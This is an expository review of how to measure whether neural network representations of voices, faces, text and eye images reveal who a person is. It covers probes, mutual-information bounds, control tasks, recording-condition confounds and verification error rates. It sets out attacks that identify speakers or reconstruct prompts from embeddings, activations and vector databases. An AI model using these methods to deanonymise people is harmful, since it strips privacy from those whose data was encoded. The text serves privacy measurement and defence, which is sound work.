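# Measuring whether a model's internal representations encode personal identity

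## Representations, identity and the attacker

A neural network processes an input in layers, each of which passes a list of numbers to the next. The list that an intermediate layer produces for one input is a *representation*, which many papers call an *embedding* or *features*. The part of the model that turns the input into this list is the *encoder*. A classifier can often identify a person from a representation, though a human could not. This matters because companies often store or transmit representations instead of the original recording, photograph or message, believing that the numbers don't reveal whose they are. Researchers measure how much identity information representations contain by training a classifier to identify people from them and measuring its accuracy.

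### A voice, a face and a sentence

In *From Sound to Occupancy*, Chae and Son (2026) built an office sensor that detects typing, coughs and page turns, so that the lights stay on while people sit still. The device samples sound 16,000 times a second. For each second, it computes the energy in 64 frequency bands at 100 successive moments, and a small network condenses these values into a vector of 32 numbers. Only this vector goes to the server. To test what an attacker could recover, Chae and Son trained a network to turn the vectors back into speech. It recovered at most 1% of the spoken words, but a classifier identified the speaker from among 40 people in 69% to 77% of the recordings, compared with 2.5% by chance.

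For images, a common encoder is CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions. One version turns a photograph into 512 numbers, and similar pictures get similar lists, so fraud teams can use it to find, say, the same background behind two identity documents. George, Yeh and colleagues (2026), in *From Measurement to Mitigation*, point out that many firms want encoders of this kind because regulation or internal policy keeps them away from face recognition. Nobody gave CLIP identity labels to learn from. Even so, when George and colleagues plotted the vectors of 1,600 photographs of 80 people, pictures of the same person visibly bunched together. (Their stricter matching tests found much less that an attacker could use.)

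Attacks recover the most from text representations. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small turns a passage into 1,536 numbers, which search tools compare to find passages with a similar meaning. In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) used it to encode prompts of 60 to 80 characters, including questions about symptoms and treatments. At four bytes a number, each vector takes up more than seventy times the space of its prompt, so it has plenty of room for the whole text. Two language models trained to reconstruct the prompts from their vectors got 47.4% of the health prompts exactly right, ignoring capitals and stray spaces. Elaasar and Lopes did not count how many names or other personal details the models recovered.

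### Where representations leave their owner's control

The office sensor has its encoder on the device and the rest of the model on a server, an arrangement called *split inference*. The usual argument for it, given in *Revisiting the Privacy Risks of Split Inference* (2025), is that the device does little work and the cloud receives only the intermediate representation, which provides "a certain level of privacy preservation". With language models, that level can be close to zero. In *What Does the Server See?*, Fan and Wang (2026) used only the activations (the numbers that pass between layers) that a server would receive to reconstruct patients' written questions to doctors, with precision and recall above 98% across six sizes of the Qwen3 model.

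Representations can also leak from vector databases. Chatbots that look things up in a company's documents keep one vector per passage in a store such as Pinecone or Chroma, and an organisation may delete the text and keep the vectors to comply with a data-minimisation policy. Anyone who copies the database then has the vectors without the text, which is what Elaasar and Lopes started from.

Communication between AI agents gives attackers a newer route to a model's representations. A transformer, the usual architecture of a language model, keeps a *key-value cache*, a store of numbers about every word it has processed. Some multi-agent systems pass these caches between agents because that is faster than writing text and reading it again. Asif, Amiri and colleagues (2026) note in *LCGuard* that private input to one agent can remain recoverable from its cache several steps later, and that an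 attacker might get at caches through a compromised agent or through logs. Caches are also harder for humans to inspect than text messages between agents.

### The person in the input and the people in the training data

Much of the research on privacy in machine learning concerns something else, namely whether a model's *weights*, the numbers that training fixes, retain people from the training data. An attacker of that sort asks whether a given speaker's recordings helped to train a voice model, which is known as membership inference. *Hearing the Whispers* (2026) reports such attacks on fine-tuned text-to-speech models. For the model that leaked least at the speaker level, the attack reached an AUC of 0.841 on one collection of voices and 0.949 on another. (AUC is the probability that the attack ranks a random training speaker above a random outsider, so 0.5 is chance.)

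A representation can identify someone who was not in the model's training data. Chae and Son's 40 speakers were all new to the encoder, so memorisation cannot explain the result, and deleting people from the training set would not have prevented it. Their likely explanation is that pitch range and timbre stay fairly stable through an utterance and survive averaging over a second, whereas the quick changes that make up words do not.

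Defences that protect training data do not protect the inputs a model receives at inference time, when the finished model is in use. Differential privacy, in its usual form, limits how much any single training record can affect a model's weights. *Robust Privacy* (2026) points out that a defence confined to training cannot, by construction, limit what a model's outputs reveal about the input it has just received. *On the Protection of Private Information in Machine Learning Systems* (2017) had already treated inputs at inference time as a separate problem. But research has been lopsided. Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Position*, reviewed 1,322 papers on AI privacy from 2016 to 2025 and found that 92% dealt with memorised training data or with cryptographic protection of conversations.

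The term "inversion" can be confusing because it has two meanings. In *Weaponizing the Exit* (2026), "model inversion" means reconstructing training data, or typical examples of it. Inverting a representation means reconstructing the current input, which is possible even if no training data has leaked.

### Four things an attacker can try

An attacker who holds a representation may want to:

- name a known person. In *closed-set identification* the attacker has a fixed list of people, with samples of each when training the attack, and picks one of them for a new input.
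- match two samples. In *open-set verification* the attacker decides whether two inputs come from the same person, who was absent from the attack's training data and whose name may remain unknown.
- infer a trait such as sex, age, accent or health. This is *attribute inference*.
- reconstruct the input, or something close to it, which is inversion.

A test for one kind of information cannot replace a test for another. The office sensor removed almost all of the words but preserved the speaker's identity. Chae and Son also trained an 8-number version of their encoder against a classifier that tried to identify the speaker. A new attacker's accuracy at identifying the speaker fell from 46.6% to 33.6%, but accuracy at guessing the speaker's sex rose from 66.7% to 85.5%. They warn that a drop in closed-set accuracy may not carry over to open-set matching.

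### Describing the attacker

A leakage figure means little without a description of who did the attacking, and four features cover most of it.

The amount of data an attacker can see matters as much as the kind. In *Privacy-Preserving End-to-End Full-Duplex Speech Dialogue Models*, Kuzmin, Zhong and colleagues (2026) studied voice assistants that keep an internal state throughout a conversation, and found that an attacker's ability to link recordings to a speaker rose sharply within the first few turns. Asif and colleagues likewise distinguish between an attacker who sees one message between agents and one who collects them all.

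*Enrolment data* are samples from a target person that the attacker already holds under that person's name. An attacker sometimes needs very few. In *What Do Sound Event Embeddings Reveal?*, Chhaglani (2027) trained a simple classifier on embeddings from CLAP, an encoder for general sounds, using one two-second clip per speaker. It reached 72% balanced accuracy among five speakers, against 20% for guessing. This shows that the attack is possible, but the test is too small to show much about how well it would work among many speakers.

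Knowledge covers the encoder and any protection on top of it. Researchers in voice anonymisation call an attacker *semi-informed* who has the protection system and trains the attack on data passed through it. Computing effort is the remaining feature. The attackers of Chae and Son, Elaasar and Lopes, Fan and Wang, and Chhaglani compare as follows:

| System under attack | Access | Enrolment data | Knowledge | Computing effort |
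|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office sound sensor (naming) | Vectors sent to the server | About 33 clean recordings for each of 40 speakers | The encoder | Small recurrent network, 40 passes over the data |
| Text vectors (inversion) | Stored vectors, plus queries to the encoder | None; 8.8 million public passages for training | Which encoder, but not its weights | About 62 hours on five GPUs |
| Split language model (inversion) | Activations that the server receives anyway | None | All the weights | 2,000 optimisation steps per prompt |
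| Sound-event embeddings (naming) | The embedding | One two-second clip for each of 5 speakers | A public encoder | Logistic regression |

### Identity in bits

All these scores depend on the attacker. Information theory supplies a quantity that does not. Write *S* for the person, *Z* for the representation, and *H(S)* for the uncertainty about the person before anyone looks at *Z*:

H(S) = −Σ p(s) log₂ p(s)

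The *mutual information* between the two is the amount by which seeing *Z* reduces that uncertainty:

I(Z;S) = H(S) − H(S|Z)

Suppose four people, Ana, Ben, Chloe and Dev, are equally likely to be speaking, so H(S) is 2 bits. If *Z* identifies the speaker exactly, I(Z;S) is the full 2 bits. If *Z* has the same distribution for every speaker, I(Z;S) is 0. If *Z* only separates Ana and Ben from Chloe and Dev, one bit of uncertainty remains, so I(Z;S) is 1 bit and the best guess is right half the time.

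Suppose a blurrier encoder always leaves one person at a probability of 0.7 and the other three at 0.1 each. The remaining uncertainty is −0.7 log₂ 0.7 − 3 × 0.1 log₂ 0.1, or about 1.36 bits, which makes I(Z;S) about 0.64 bits. Yet the best guess is right 70% of the time. The blurry encoder therefore leaks less than the clean split when measured by mutual information, but more when measured by accuracy. An attacker with a single guess would rather have the blurry encoder, while an attacker who has other clues to narrow down a pair might prefer the clean split.

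Mutual information is attractive because it captures nonlinear relationships as well as linear ones, and is zero only when the two variables are independent (Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman, 2025, *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data*).

It is hard to compute because the formula needs the probability of every combination of person and representation, and researchers have only a finite number of samples. Abdelaleem and colleagues roughly estimate that if each number in a vector ranges over ten times the width of the finest detail that matters, the number of samples must be well above 10 to the power of the number of dimensions. For the office sensor's 32 numbers, that is more than 10³² recordings. Conventional estimators often fail beyond about ten dimensions. Neural networks can do better. Abdelaleem and colleagues used them to get reliable estimates on synthetic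 data with 500 dimensions from as few as 256 samples, but only where a few hidden factors drove the relationship between the variables. A developer would have to establish separately whether identity in a given encoder has such a simple structure.

McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, proved a more general limit. If a method uses *N* samples to compute a lower bound on mutual information, and that bound holds with 99% confidence for any data distribution, then with high probability the bound will be no larger than 2 ln *N* + 5 nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). For a million samples, this ceiling is about 47 bits. That is a severe limit for whole images or paragraphs, but singling out one person among eight billion takes only 33 bits, so the ceiling is not the main obstacle for identity.

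A more serious problem is that these methods produce *lower* limits, while a developer who wants to claim that features identify nobody needs an upper one. In the four-person example, an estimate of "at least 0.1 bits" is compatible with the full 2 bits. The only upper limit available without further work is H(S), the total uncertainty about who somebody is.

### What later processing can do

One result about mutual information is both exact and useful without any estimation. Suppose the person *S* influences the input *X*, the encoder computes *Z* from *X*, and some later step computes *Z′* from *Z* alone. Then

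I(Z′;S) ≤ I(Z;S) ≤ I(X;S)

By the *data-processing inequality*, no computation on a representation can add information about the person. If an encoder on a phone removes all information about identity, the cloud cannot recover it from the vectors alone. An account number or network address sent with the vector can still reveal identity, and the inequality does not rule out identification by an attacker who combines the vector with other data about the same person.

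A reversible step preserves all the information about the writer. Fan and Wang cite a proof that language models almost surely produce different activations for different prompts, in which case the activations contain everything about the writer that the prompt did. Mutual information measures all of it, including information that no practical attack could extract.

The inequality also doesn't tell us how easily an attacker can extract the information. Kuzmin and colleagues trained a speaker-matching attacker on individual layers of Moshi, one of the voice-dialogue models they tested. They scored it by *equal error rate*, the error rate at the threshold where false matches and missed matches are equally frequent (50% is chance, and higher means more private). The equal error rate was 7.3% on the first layer and 5.6% on the middle one. The middle layer is computed from the first, so it cannot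 contain more information about the speaker. Either the information was easier to extract from the middle layer, or the attacker happened to train better on it.

### Why success and failure do not weigh the same

A successful attack shows that the information is in the representation, provided the test is fair. Chae and Son put alternate recordings of each speaker into the training and test sets, so their classifier may have learned characteristics of the microphone along with the voice. A finding from a fair test also holds for any attacker who sees everything the original attacker sees and more. *Separating Measurement Failures from Defence Failures in Split Language-Model Privacy* (2026) states this as a proposition, reasoning that the second attacker can ignore the extra information and run the same attack with the same success.

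By the same proposition, however, a failed attack by the weaker attacker sets no useful upper limit on what the stronger one can recover. The failure does not even rule out a better attack from the same position.

Asif and colleagues measure leakage by how much worse an attacker guesses the private input without the cache than with it. On average, this gap can't exceed the mutual information, and it equals the mutual information only if the attacker's decoder is perfect, so they assume a sufficiently strong adversary. With four equally likely speakers, for example, a badly trained classifier that gives each of them 25% every time has a gap of zero, even when the representation determines who is speaking.

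Careful researchers limit their negative results to the attacks they tried. Chae and Son interpret their figure of 1% of words as meaning that their own decoder and recogniser failed, "not that every attacker would". George and colleagues could not rebuild faces from CLIP vectors, but they say this proves nothing about privacy because the outcome depends on the image generator and the computing budget. Kuzmin and colleagues gave a dialogue model a new encoder with a built-in voice anonymiser. Turning the anonymiser on raised the attacker's equal error rate from 11.2% to 41.0%, close to the 50% expected by chance. They describe their attacker as giving a lower bound on leakage, because a public competition had already shown that stronger attackers can lower such error rates.

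## Training a classifier to name known people

The simplest attack on a representation is to train a classifier to name the person whose data produced it. Researchers call this classifier a *probe* when it is small and the encoder stays fixed. It performs closed-set identification, meaning it can name only people in its training data.

### The experiment, step by step

Chiu, Fung and colleagues (2025), in *A Large-Scale Probing Analysis of Speaker-Specific Attributes in Self-Supervised Speech Representations*, probed eleven versions of speech models such as wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and WavLM. These models learn from unlabelled audio, by predicting stretches of it that the training procedure hides. The experiment went like this:

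1. *Freeze the encoder.* Chiu and colleagues downloaded the finished models and left their weights alone. Had the encoder kept learning, the speaker labels could have taught it to store identity, and the score would not describe the model that people actually use.
2. *Collect labelled representations.* They ran recordings of 1,327 speakers through each model and averaged every layer's output over time. This gave one vector of 768 to 1,280 numbers per recording and layer, which they labelled with the speaker.
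3. *Split the data.* They used 212,400 recordings for training, 23,603 for validation and 200 for the final test. The same speakers appear in training and validation, as closed-set identification requires.
4. *Train the probe.* Theirs was a network with one hidden layer of 500 units, which saw the training data once. They trained one for each layer and picked the layer with the best validation score.
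5. *Compare with chance.* A blind guess among 1,327 speakers is right less than 0.1% of the time. On WavLM-Large, the probe named the speaker in 98.7% of the validation recordings and in 199 of the 200 test recordings.

If some people have many more recordings than others, a probe can beat the one-in-*N* accuracy of random guessing by always naming the most frequent person. *Balanced accuracy* avoids this by computing accuracy separately for each person and averaging the results.

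### From a classifier's loss to bits

A probe usually outputs a probability for each person, and training minimises its *loss*, the average of −log₂ of the probability it gave to the right one. That loss gives a lower limit on mutual information. As before, *S* is the person and *Z* the representation. If *L* is the loss on recordings that the probe did not train on, then

I(Z;S) ≥ H(S) − L

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, derive this by splitting the loss into two parts:

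L = H(S|Z) + D

Here H(S|Z) is the uncertainty about S that would remain for a perfect attacker. *D*, the Kullback–Leibler divergence averaged over representations, measures how far the probe's probabilities are from the true ones. Because *D* is never negative, the loss is at least H(S|Z), so subtracting the loss from H(S) never overestimates the mutual information between S and Z.

An accurate probe can still give a useless bound if it is overconfident. In the earlier example with four equally likely speakers, H(S) is 2 bits. A probe that is right 70% of the time, and gives its answer a probability of 0.7 and the other three 0.1 each, has a loss of about 1.36 bits, so the representation contains at least 0.64 bits about the speaker. If the probe is right just as often but always gives its answer a probability of 0.999 and splits the rest evenly, its loss is about 3.5 bits and the bound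 is negative.

The bound holds for any probe and gets tighter as the probe improves, so Pimentel and colleagues conclude that one should always use the best-performing probe available, however complex. This went against the common advice to keep probes simple, but it suits privacy work, since attackers have no reason to limit themselves to simple ones.

The gap *D* is a risk for anyone defending a representation. *Data-driven Regularized Inference Privacy* (2020) points out that if the probe matches the true probabilities poorly, a defence tuned against such a bound can leave much more leakage than the bound indicates.

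A low estimate of identity information can also be mistaken for an upper bound. *Mixed-Precision Information Bottlenecks for On-Device Trait-State Disentanglement in Bipolar Agitation Detection* (2026) describes an embedding meant to capture a patient's agitation without the patient's identity. A nearest-neighbour estimator put its speaker information at 0.89 bits, which the paper contrasts with the roughly 6.6 bits needed to identify one of 120 speakers (log₂ 120 is in fact 6.9). But the estimator doesn't provide an upper bound. Even if 0.89 bits were exactly right, it would be an average, and an embedding that fully identified the speaker in one recording out of eight and revealed nothing in the other seven would have about the same average.

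### What a given class of probes can extract

Mutual information counts everything that an attacker with unlimited computing power could extract. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, replaced the unlimited attacker with a chosen class *V* of predictors, for example all linear classifiers. Their *usable information* is

I_V(Z→S) = H_V(S) − H_V(S|Z)

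where H_V(S|Z) is the lowest average loss that any predictor in *V* can reach when it sees *Z*, and H_V(S) is the lowest it can reach without seeing *Z*. If *V* contains every possible predictor, this is ordinary mutual information.

Suppose a representation consists of two numbers, each either +1 or −1, and all four combinations are equally common. The speaker is Ana when the signs agree and Ben when they differ. The representation contains one bit of information about the speaker. Logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, can do no better than assign Ana and Ben 50% probability each, so it can use none of that information. A network with one hidden layer, however, can recover the whole bit.

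Computation can create usable information, so usable information doesn't obey the data-processing inequality. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message, which in theory carries as much information as the plain text, though a reader with ordinary computing power can use hardly any of it before decryption. This may be why Kuzmin and colleagues' attacker matched speakers better from the middle layer of Moshi than from its first layer, although the middle layer can't contain more information.

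Usable information is also much easier to estimate. Xu and colleagues prove that, if the class of classifiers isn't too complex and the losses are bounded, the error typically shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, so four times as many samples halve it. But the guarantee covers only the chosen class. If a developer shows that linear classifiers can extract almost nothing, an attacker can still train a nonlinear one.

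### Control tasks

A probe with enough capacity might score well by memorising. To detect this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, also trained probes on a control task with no real pattern to learn. The main task was to predict each word's part of speech from the representations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 part-of-speech tags and kept that tag wherever the word occurred. A probe can only solve the control task by recognising each word and remembering its tag.

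A linear probe scored 97.2% on part-of-speech tagging and 71.2% on a control task that measures memorisation. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between a probe's two scores its *selectivity*, which was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the larger one. The larger probe was practically no better at tagging, but much better at memorising. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, still presents control tasks as the baseline for probes.

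Pimentel and colleagues argue that, in terms of information, a probe learning a task is no different from a representation encoding it. For identity they seem to be mostly right. Names are arbitrary labels, so any attacker who names people has to memorise which voice goes with which name. Memorising the training recordings doesn't help with new ones, unless something other than the person links the two sets.

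A control for identity should therefore test for such a link. The crudest version shuffles the names among the recordings. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Where Does Timbre Hide?*, which tested which sound frequencies carry a speaker's identity. With 100 English speakers, a classifier given only the 1 to 4 kHz band was right 92.1% of the time. With shuffled labels, accuracy stayed near 1%. A classifier given only each clip's duration and loudness was right 5% to 6% of the time.

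Shuffling the names can fail to reveal that a classifier relies on the recording session, because it breaks the names' link to the sessions as well as to the voices. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses a more targeted control for a similar problem. Its probes predict whether patching a hidden state from a chain of reasoning into a language model will succeed, and states from early in the chain succeed more often. One of its controls therefore gives all the states at a position the same random label, which a probe can only learn by identifying the position.

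One control is to give each recording session a single random name and train the probe to predict it. If the probe does almost as well on those names as on the real ones, it can recognise sessions, and much of its score on the real names may come from that. The control requires several sessions per person, because if each person was recorded in only one session, no control can separate the person from the session.

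### An audit of four sound-event encoders

Chhaglani tested CLAP as part of an audit of four encoders for general sounds. The task was to name which of five speakers was in a clip after training on a single two-second sample of each. Chhaglani used 100 two-second clips of three men and two women from Common Voice, a crowd-sourced speech collection. In each run, Chhaglani set aside five clips per speaker for testing, picked one other clip per speaker for enrolment, and trained logistic regression on the five enrolment clips. The naming scores in the table below are averages over ten runs, and the scores for telling men from women are averages over 20 random splits of the clips.

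The audit's second measure needs no speaker labels. Chhaglani ran the same clips through ECAPA-TDNN, a model that other researchers trained to recognise speakers, and measured how strongly each encoder's vectors depend on ECAPA-TDNN's. The method, *canonical correlation analysis* (CCA), looks for a weighted sum of the numbers in each vector, chosen so that the two sums correlate as strongly as possible across the clips, and then for further such pairs. Chhaglani first compressed each vector to 10 numbers, then found five pairs of sums and estimated the mutual information within each pair.

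| Encoder | Naming one of 5 speakers (chance 0.20) | Mean correlation with ECAPA-TDNN | Mean mutual information per pair | Telling men from women (chance 0.50) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLAP | 0.72 | 0.733 | 0.448 | 1.00 |
| PANNs | 0.52 | 0.671 | 0.325 | 0.83 |
| AST | 0.51 | 0.647 | 0.276 | 0.88 |
| YAMNet | 0.43 | 0.646 | 0.264 | 0.73 |

Both measures put CLAP first and YAMNet last. Chhaglani treats the second measure as an indicator of leakage, not as an estimate of I(Z;S), which seems right. In *On the stability of canonical correlation analysis and partial least squares*, Helmer, Warrington and colleagues (2024) simulated data with known correlations and found that CCA overestimates them when it is fitted and scored on the same small sample. They describe about five samples per feature as typical of brain research and show that this is often too few. The audit has exactly that ratio,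 with 100 clips and 20 features, and Chhaglani mentions no held-out clips for this step. The bias should affect all four encoders to a similar degree, so CLAP's lead may well be real, but the gap between AST and YAMNet is not evidence of a real difference.

Seo, Aulov and colleagues (2025) at NIST, the US standards institute, use a related measure in *Evaluating Identity Leakage in Speaker De-Identification Systems*. They combine CCA with a second similarity score to compare embeddings, and report the result alongside two error rates from actual attacks.

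A test on five speakers doesn't show how well the attack would work on hundreds, and it makes the comparison with chance misleading. An attacker who could only tell men from women, and then guessed, would be right a third of the time for the men and half the time for the women. This gives a balanced accuracy of 0.40, so YAMNet's 0.43 may reflect very little information about individuals.

Results also depend on which five people are included. *A Geometry-Limited Identification Floor and Its Consequences for Voice-Clone Attribution* (2026) finds that, among Japanese speakers, the equal error rate for identifying professional voice actors is about 23 times as high as for speakers reading sentences neutrally, mainly because the actors vary their own voices so much. The spread over Chhaglani's ten runs doesn't capture this uncertainty, because every run uses the same five people.

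The test for telling men from women has a different flaw. Chhaglani split the clips at random, 75% for training and 25% for testing, so the same speakers could be in both sets. A probe could then learn to recognise the five voices and remember which two belong to women, without learning anything about women's voices in general. It could do equally well on any arbitrary division of the five people into two groups, which a control task would check. CLAP's perfect score therefore applies only to these five speakers, as Chhaglani acknowledges. Measuring whether the probe generalises requires testing it on people who were absent from training, and five speakers are too few for that.

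### Which layers carry the speaker

A developer who sends representations to a server can choose which layer to send, so it would be useful to know which layers contain the most information about speaker identity. Zhou and colleagues trained probes on every layer of four speech models to identify 20 Mandarin speakers (chance is 5%). They also compressed each vector from the best layer to 8 numbers using *principal component analysis* (PCA), which keeps the directions in which the vectors vary most.

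| Model | Best layer | Accuracy there | Accuracy at the final layer | Best layer cut to 8 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WavLM | 1 of 12 | 99.8% | 94.8% | 85.3% |
| HuBERT | 5 of 12 | 99.5% | 95.3% | 69.2% |
| wav2vec 2.0 | 1 of 12 | 99.3% | 95.0% | 82.2% |
| Whisper | 3 of 6 | 97.5% | 92.0% | 74.5% |

With only 20 speakers, nearly all scores are above 90%, which hides differences between layers. On a second collection with 98 speakers, WavLM's layers 0 to 4 still reached 96.5% to 97.7%, but layers 9 to 12 fell to about 76%. This fits a widespread view that early layers store the sound of a voice and later ones mostly the words. *Interpreting Speaker Characteristics in the Dimensions of Self-Supervised Speech Features* (2026) also finds that most voice characteristics correlate best with layers 1 to 10 of these models.

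The pattern isn't reliable enough to build a privacy claim on, though. Chiu and colleagues found the best speaker accuracy for the large version of wav2vec 2.0 at layer 19 of 24, with 96.0% on the validation recordings. In several large models the accuracy dipped in the middle layers and then rose again. Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, found that the speaker became easier to identify towards the later layers even in the small version of wav2vec 2.0. At the best layer, a linear probe reached a balanced accuracy of 94.5% from single frames, each covering about 25 thousandths of a second. (They split their data at random within each speaker. If they did so frame by frame, frames of the same recording ended up on both sides, which would inflate the score.)

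Some of the disagreement probably comes from how the models were trained. HuBERT is trained in rounds, and in each round a new model learns to predict labels made by clustering the previous model's representations. Huo and Dunbar (2025), in *Iterative refinement, not training objective, makes HuBERT behave differently from wav2vec 2.0*, trained such models and used CCA to measure how strongly each layer correlates with the speaker. After one round, the correlation was highest in the final layers. It dropped sharply there after the second round and further after the third. Giving HuBERT the training objective of wav2vec 2.0 made no comparable difference. Later training also matters. When Shen and colleagues probed a wav2vec 2.0 model tuned for speech recognition, speaker accuracy fell towards the final layers but stayed above the baseline.

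Shen and colleagues also reversed the probe, predicting the representation from the speaker's name, the speech sounds and acoustic measurements. They then left out one of these at a time to see how much worse the prediction became. At every layer of the untuned model, leaving out the speaker's name worsened the prediction less than leaving out the sounds or the acoustics. So identity can account for a small share of what is in a representation and still be easy to extract.

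A model doesn't need speaker labels in training to do well at this. Chiu and colleagues ran the same probe on five models built only to recognise speakers, and the best scored 98.4% on the validation recordings, slightly below WavLM-Large, which was trained without speaker labels. Turning the representations into discrete tokens doesn't remove identity either. Zhou and colleagues replaced each HuBERT vector with the number of the nearest of 1,000 clusters and counted how often each number occurred in a recording. Using only those counts, a classifier named the speaker correctly 94.0% of the time at layer 1 and 84.2% at layer 12. They recommend testing the exact representation that the downstream system uses.

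### Microphones, rooms and headsets

All these scores could partly reflect something other than the person's identity. In 1962 Lawrence Kersta, who popularised the term "voiceprint", reported identifying speakers correctly 99.65% of the time by comparing pictures of their speech. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Voiceprint Fallacy*, recount that the test was closed-set and used recordings made at about the same time, and that forensic experts later rejected the method. They see a similar risk in modern systems, whose embeddings also encode recording conditions and whose performance can get much worse when those conditions change.

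Several experiments show the effect of the recording device. *What Does the Speaker Embedding Encode?* (2025) reports that classifiers trained on three older kinds of speaker embedding could identify which of six handsets had made a recording, with accuracy well above the 16.7% expected by chance. In *Do Speech Representations Preserve Regional Accent Across Read and Spontaneous Speech?* (2026), a probe that distinguished nine regional accents scored 0.36 when the training and test recordings came from the same microphone and 0.27 when they didn't, compared with 0.11 by chance.

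Common Voice volunteers record themselves, so a speaker's recordings may share a microphone and room as well as a voice. In both halves of Chhaglani's audit, this could affect the results. The probe could pick up the microphone and room, and so could the CCA measure if ECAPA-TDNN's vectors also reflect the microphone.

The clearest demonstration comes from eye tracking. In *Lensless Gaze Is Not Private by Default*, Vimalkanth and Mitra (2026) studied a headset camera with a coded mask instead of a lens, so its pictures look like noise to a human. They simulated this camera on eye images of 36 people and measured how well a probe could name the person at successive stages of the pipeline, where chance accuracy was 2.8%. For each person, they used three blocks of 25 consecutive frames as enrolment data and a fourth as the test.

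| What the attacker sees | Size | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original picture of the eye | 3,072 numbers | 97.7% |
| Simulated lensless picture | 3,072 numbers | 96.7% |
| Encoder's embedding | 192 numbers | 94.3% |
| The embedding cut down by PCA | 8 numbers | 93.2% |
| Bottleneck of a separate model trained to predict gaze | 8 numbers | 77.5% |
| Predicted gaze direction | 3 numbers | 72.6% |
| Gaze direction rounded to a grid | One of 128 cells | 38.1% |
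| What the rounding discards | 3 numbers | 62.1% |

The lensless camera hides the eye from human viewers but does little to stop a classifier from identifying the person. Rounding the gaze direction reduces identification the most and adds only 0.29 degrees of gaze error, but the remainder that rounding discards can also identify people if a device stores or logs it. The score for that remainder depends heavily on the probe. A linear probe scored 34.1%, the small neural network in the table scored 62.1%, and a probe that looks up the five most similar enrolment samples scored 81.3%.

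Then Vimalkanth and Mitra reduced each original picture to six numbers describing where the eye sits in the frame and how bright the image is. A classifier using only these numbers identified the person 95.5% of the time. Much of the success at the earlier stages could therefore come from how the headset sat on each person's face and from the lighting. When they subtracted everything a linear formula could predict from the six numbers, accuracy on the lensless pictures fell only from 96.7% to 95.1%. So the pictures also contain other identifying information, though that too could be specific to the recording.

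Accuracy on the lensless pictures also depended on how the frames were split between training and test. It was 99.7% when frames were assigned at random, 96.7% when they were assigned in consecutive blocks, and 91.5% with the largest possible gap between training and test. Neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so a random split of video frames, or of short clips from one recording, can easily overstate leakage.

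Whether a headset's position counts as leakage depends on the attacker. *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix* (2026) notes that a successful speech probe may use a correlate that the model ignores. That matters to anyone studying how the model works, but not to an attacker. Vimalkanth and Mitra argue that any cue stable enough to identify an enrolled user is part of the attack surface once it leaves the device. An attacker who gets a labelled sample and an unlabelled one from the same session can match them by the lighting as well as by the eye.

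An attacker whose samples are a month old may identify people much less accurately. Zhou and colleagues found that accuracy can fall sharply when people change their way of speaking. They trained a classifier on 10,000 recordings of 100 people reading aloud, then tested it on the same people singing, and it named the right person 23.7% of the time. Vimalkanth and Mitra could not test whether people enrolled during one wearing of the headset could be identified during another, because their dataset doesn't record separate sessions.

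## Matching people the attacker never trained on

A probe can identify only the people in its training data, but many attackers want to identify someone else. For example, an attacker with a voice message from a target and a stolen database of voice vectors may want to know which vectors come from the target, even though the attack wasn't trained on the target or anyone in the database. In this task, called open-set verification, the attacker uses one group of people to learn what makes two representations of the same person alike, then compares representations of people outside that group.

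### From a score to a decision

Vargas Quiros, Bontempi and colleagues (2026) built a system that catches retinal photographs filed under the wrong patient, described in *Robust retinal identity matching for patient identity verification and retrieval*. Unlike CLIP or a speech recogniser, its encoder was trained on identity labels, but their test follows the usual verification procedure.

They began with a scoring function, which measures how similar two inputs are. They trained a network on 227,004 photographs of 21,851 eyes so that photographs of the same eye received nearby vectors, and used the distance between two vectors as the score. An attacker attacking somebody else's encoder can instead train a small network on its representations, or use *cosine similarity*, the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which needs no training.

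Vargas Quiros and colleagues then enrolled each new eye with reference photographs under a patient's name, and the system scored a further photograph against them. To create wrong pairs, they swapped in a photograph of a different patient but kept the camera, the part of the retina and the side (left or right eye) the same. Otherwise the system could have rejected many wrong pairs just because the camera differed.

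Deciding whether a pair matches requires a threshold on its score. The thresholds were calibrated on 3,123 other eyes, because tuning them on the test pairs would fit them too closely to those pairs and make the errors look too small.

When the system wrongly flagged 0.5% of correctly filed photographs, it missed 0.04% of misfiled ones in the Rotterdam Study, 0.11% in an American eye-disease study and 0.93% in UK Biobank. An attacker using it at the same settings to look for matches would accept 99.5% of true matches and those same percentages of false ones.

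The Rotterdam photographs were split by eye rather than by person, so a photograph of a test patient's other eye could have been in the training set. The other two collections don't have this problem.

### Two ways to report the errors

Raising the threshold reduces false matches but misses more true ones. Suppose an attack on voice vectors gives these invented scores:

- five same-person pairs: 0.92, 0.85, 0.65, 0.55, 0.41
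- ten different-person pairs: 0.71, 0.58, 0.49, 0.44, 0.39, 0.33, 0.30, 0.25, 0.19, 0.12

The attacker accepts every pair that scores at or above the threshold.

| Threshold | True matches accepted | True matches missed | False matches accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 4 of 5 (80%) | 20% | 2 of 10 (20%) |
| 0.60 | 3 of 5 (60%) | 40% | 1 of 10 (10%) |
| 0.75 | 2 of 5 (40%) | 60% | 0 of 10 |

At a threshold of 0.50, both error rates are 20%, which is the equal error rate (EER). The EER is convenient because it doesn't require choosing a threshold, and it is a standard score in speech privacy, including the VoicePrivacy challenges for voice anonymisers. But it describes the attack at a threshold nobody searching a large database would use, because it accepts one stranger in five as a match.

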